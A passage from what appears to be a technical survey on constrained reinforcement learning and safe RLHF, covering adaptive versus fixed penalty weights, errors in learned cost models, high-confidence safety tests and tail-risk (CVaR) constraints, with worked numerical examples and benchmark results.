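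A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The failure of fixed weights here has a different cause from the one in the two-speed robot. RLHF also penalises the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this training, with some weight τ. For a fixed λ, the best policy is then unique:

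π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) + λc(x, y)) / τ).

The constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, so it is this policy with λ = λ*. In theory, a weight fixed at λ* would do as well as an adaptive one. An adaptive multiplier helps because the right weight can be found during training, and perhaps also because the weight can change as the network does.

### Fixing the penalty in advance

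In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty U on the shortfall alone. This kind of penalty is exact once U exceeds λ*. They object to the adaptive multiplier because its guarantees hold only for averages over training.

The theorem bounds both lost reward and constraint violation. If rewards are at most R in absolute size and U is at least R/ε, then the best penalised policy earns at least as much reward as the best safe policy and violates the constraint by at most ε. A policy with a violation above ε would have a penalised score below R − Uε, which is at most zero. The best safe policy incurs no penalty and, according to the proof, scores at least zero.

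That last step requires the best safe policy to have a non-negative reward value, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose the only safe response has reward −1 and exactly meets the threshold, and an unsafe one has reward 1 and misses it by 1. For ε = 0.6, the theorem requires U ≥ 1.67. With U = 1.67, the safe response scores −1 and the unsafe one −0.67, so the policy that maximises the penalised reward is unsafe. Doubling the required penalty to 2R/ε repairs the proof.

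The theorem also concerns the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which PPO may not find, and omits the KL term used in training. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate penalty by experiment. With U = 30, the cost model classed every tested response as safe, but the language model became less helpful. With an adaptive weight between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) stayed unsafe. The fixed weight was also at least three times as large as the adaptive one, so these results do not show that fixed weights are better. If rewards reach 3 in absolute value, the repaired theorem with U = 30 allows a violation of up to 0.2 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

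Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. They argue that rankings can push a safe response into the unsafe region, because k responses give k labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons. In their example, one safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and about five responses are enough to push the cost of a slightly worse but still safe one up to 0.1. The example depends on that cost being fixed, since training could otherwise satisfy both the labels and the ranking by lowering both costs, for instance to −10 and −5.

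Pandit and colleagues' model gave safe responses to 106 of 120 new jailbreak prompts, compared with 22 for a Safe RLHF model, but the responses were judged by the cost model from their own training. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Across 1,172 prompts, the new model won 59 per cent of the comparisons for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness, counting a tie as half a win. The two models differed in both cost model and penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes, which Pandit and colleagues leave to future work.

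A system can also apply the same penalty when the model is already in use. It draws several responses, scores each by its reward minus U times its own excess cost, and returns the best. Pandit and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of responses are safe with ten draws, against 60 per cent for Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off during decoding, as the model generates text. If the scores are imperfect, drawing more responses does not always help, because a larger set is more likely to contain a harmful response that the cost model wrongly rates as safe.

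### When the learned cost is wrong

Every guarantee so far applies to the cost model's score, not to actual harm. In language-model training, the cost model has the same role as the simulator with too much grip, and generating more responses does not correct the cost model's errors.

Human checks indicate how large the error in a learned cost can be. Pandit and colleagues' cost model accepted 898 of 1,000 responses from their own language model, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. A lenient cost model leaves such violations undetected, so a constraint on the learned cost does not discourage them. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 230 of the same responses, of which 13 were judged unsafe. It must also have rejected at least 625 responses that the experts considered safe, so its errors mostly reduce helpfulness.

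Human labels are uncertain too. In Dai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers agreed on safety about 67 per cent of the time. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched the safety labels for 86 per cent of test responses and the rankings for 70 per cent of pairs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the sampling error in this problem. The method trains a model under a deliberately strict constraint, then tests it on prompts held back from training. It returns the model if a lower confidence bound on the average safety score is above the threshold, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The probability that it returns a model that breaks the constraint is at most δ, which the user chooses.

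Suppose 1,000 held-out responses have an average safety score of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, with a threshold of zero and δ = 0.05. The lower bound is 0.1 − 1.65 × 2/√1000, or about −0.004, so the model fails. With the same average and standard deviation from 2,000 responses, the bound is about 0.026, so the model passes.

The test works for any network and any training method, because the held-out prompts played no part in choosing the policy. It needs no uniform concentration, no bound on λ* and no averaging. Its confidence interval is approximate unless the sample average is normally distributed, but Chittepu and colleagues also give a version without this assumption. The guarantee does not cover lost reward. An operator who keeps retraining and retesting on the same prompts will also eventually pass by luck.

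It also treats the cost model as the definition of harm. Chittepu and colleagues train theirs on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues use to fix the zero point. Rankings do not determine where zero lies, so a threshold of zero does not correspond to a fixed level of harm. A language model could pass the test with high confidence and still be harmful by its users' standards.

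A bound on actual violation needs an assumption about the cost model's accuracy. Let e² be its mean squared error on responses from the reference model, and define the coverage

C = Σ π(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x),

averaged over prompts. C is 1 if training changes nothing and grows as the trained model favours responses that were rare before. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true and the learned safety values of the trained policy differ by at most

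e·√C.

With e = 0.1 and C = 4, the true violation can exceed the learned one by 0.2, so raising the threshold by 0.2 would prevent it. With C = 100, the possible error is 1, the whole range of a cost between 0 and 1. A cost model can therefore be accurate on ordinary responses but useless for a policy that has moved far from them. The KL penalty helps by discouraging such moves.

Pandit and colleagues use similar quantities to bound how far their choice among several draws falls short of the best possible penalised score. They assume the reward and cost models both have small mean squared errors on the reference model's responses. The printed bound appears to omit a factor of 1 + U, since the penalty multiplies the cost model's error. With U = 30, including this factor would make the effect of such errors 31 times larger. The bound covers only reward minus penalty, so it limits lost reward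 and violation together, not separately.

### Constraining the bad tail

A perfectly accurate average can still hide rare disasters, as the high quantiles in the Car Goal table show. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, constrain the tail instead. Their main example is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share β of outcomes. For a safety signal c, it equals

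max over t of E[ t − max(0, t − c)/β ].

The best t is the cut-off below which the worst share β of outcomes lies. Optimised certainty equivalents generalise this formula by replacing max(0, t − c)/β with other functions.

For a fixed t, the expression in brackets is an ordinary per-step signal, so the problem is an ordinary CMDP, and strong duality holds if some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Lee and colleagues run PPO on the weighted signals, adjust λ and t by gradient steps, and repeat. The multiplier argument is exact if such a margin exists for every t in a region around the best t and the search stays in that region, but the designer cannot check this beforehand.

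The convergence guarantee is weaker. With noisy gradients, the theorem shows that about ε⁻⁸ updates bring λ and t close to a point where they stop improving, if each update uses a nearly optimal policy. That point may not be the best solution, and the theorem does not bound lost reward and violation separately.

In this method, the "outcomes" are single steps weighted by the occupancy measure, not whole episodes. This makes the problem tractable but ignores how bad steps cluster. If bad steps are equally severe and discounting is weak, a robot with one bad step in every episode gets roughly the same tail value as one with a hundred bad steps in every hundredth episode. The tail also adds little when the signal is only 0 or 1. If the probability of a collision is p, with p ≤ β, the tail value is 1 − p/β, so the constraint is just a stricter limit on p. With β = 0.5 and a tail threshold of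 0.8, the delivery robot may crash on at most 10 per cent of trips and has to drive slowly every time.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Safety-Gymnasium, a newer collection of such tasks, and added random noise to the robots' actions. On four navigation tasks they compared it with PPO trained without a constraint:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, Lee and colleagues | Reward, PPO | Reward, Lee and colleagues |
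|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The zeros are averages over only ten episodes. Even if a quarter of all episodes contained a violation, ten in a row would be free of violations about 6 per cent of the time. In Button, the agent gave up almost 90 per cent of the reward. The table has no comparison with a constraint on the mean, so we can't tell how much of that loss comes from constraining the tail instead. In Push, the constrained agent earned more than the unconstrained one, so the constraint seems to have guided it towards the task.

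The other tests limited the speed of walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Speed varies continuously, so a tail constraint can do more here than make violations less frequent. After long training, λ and t settled into small oscillations around steady values. Over 100 further episodes, t matched the speed that the robots exceeded on a share β of steps, as expected from the theory. The robots also moved more cautiously than those trained without a constraint. Training took 5 to 18 million steps and required tuning the step sizes for both λ and t.
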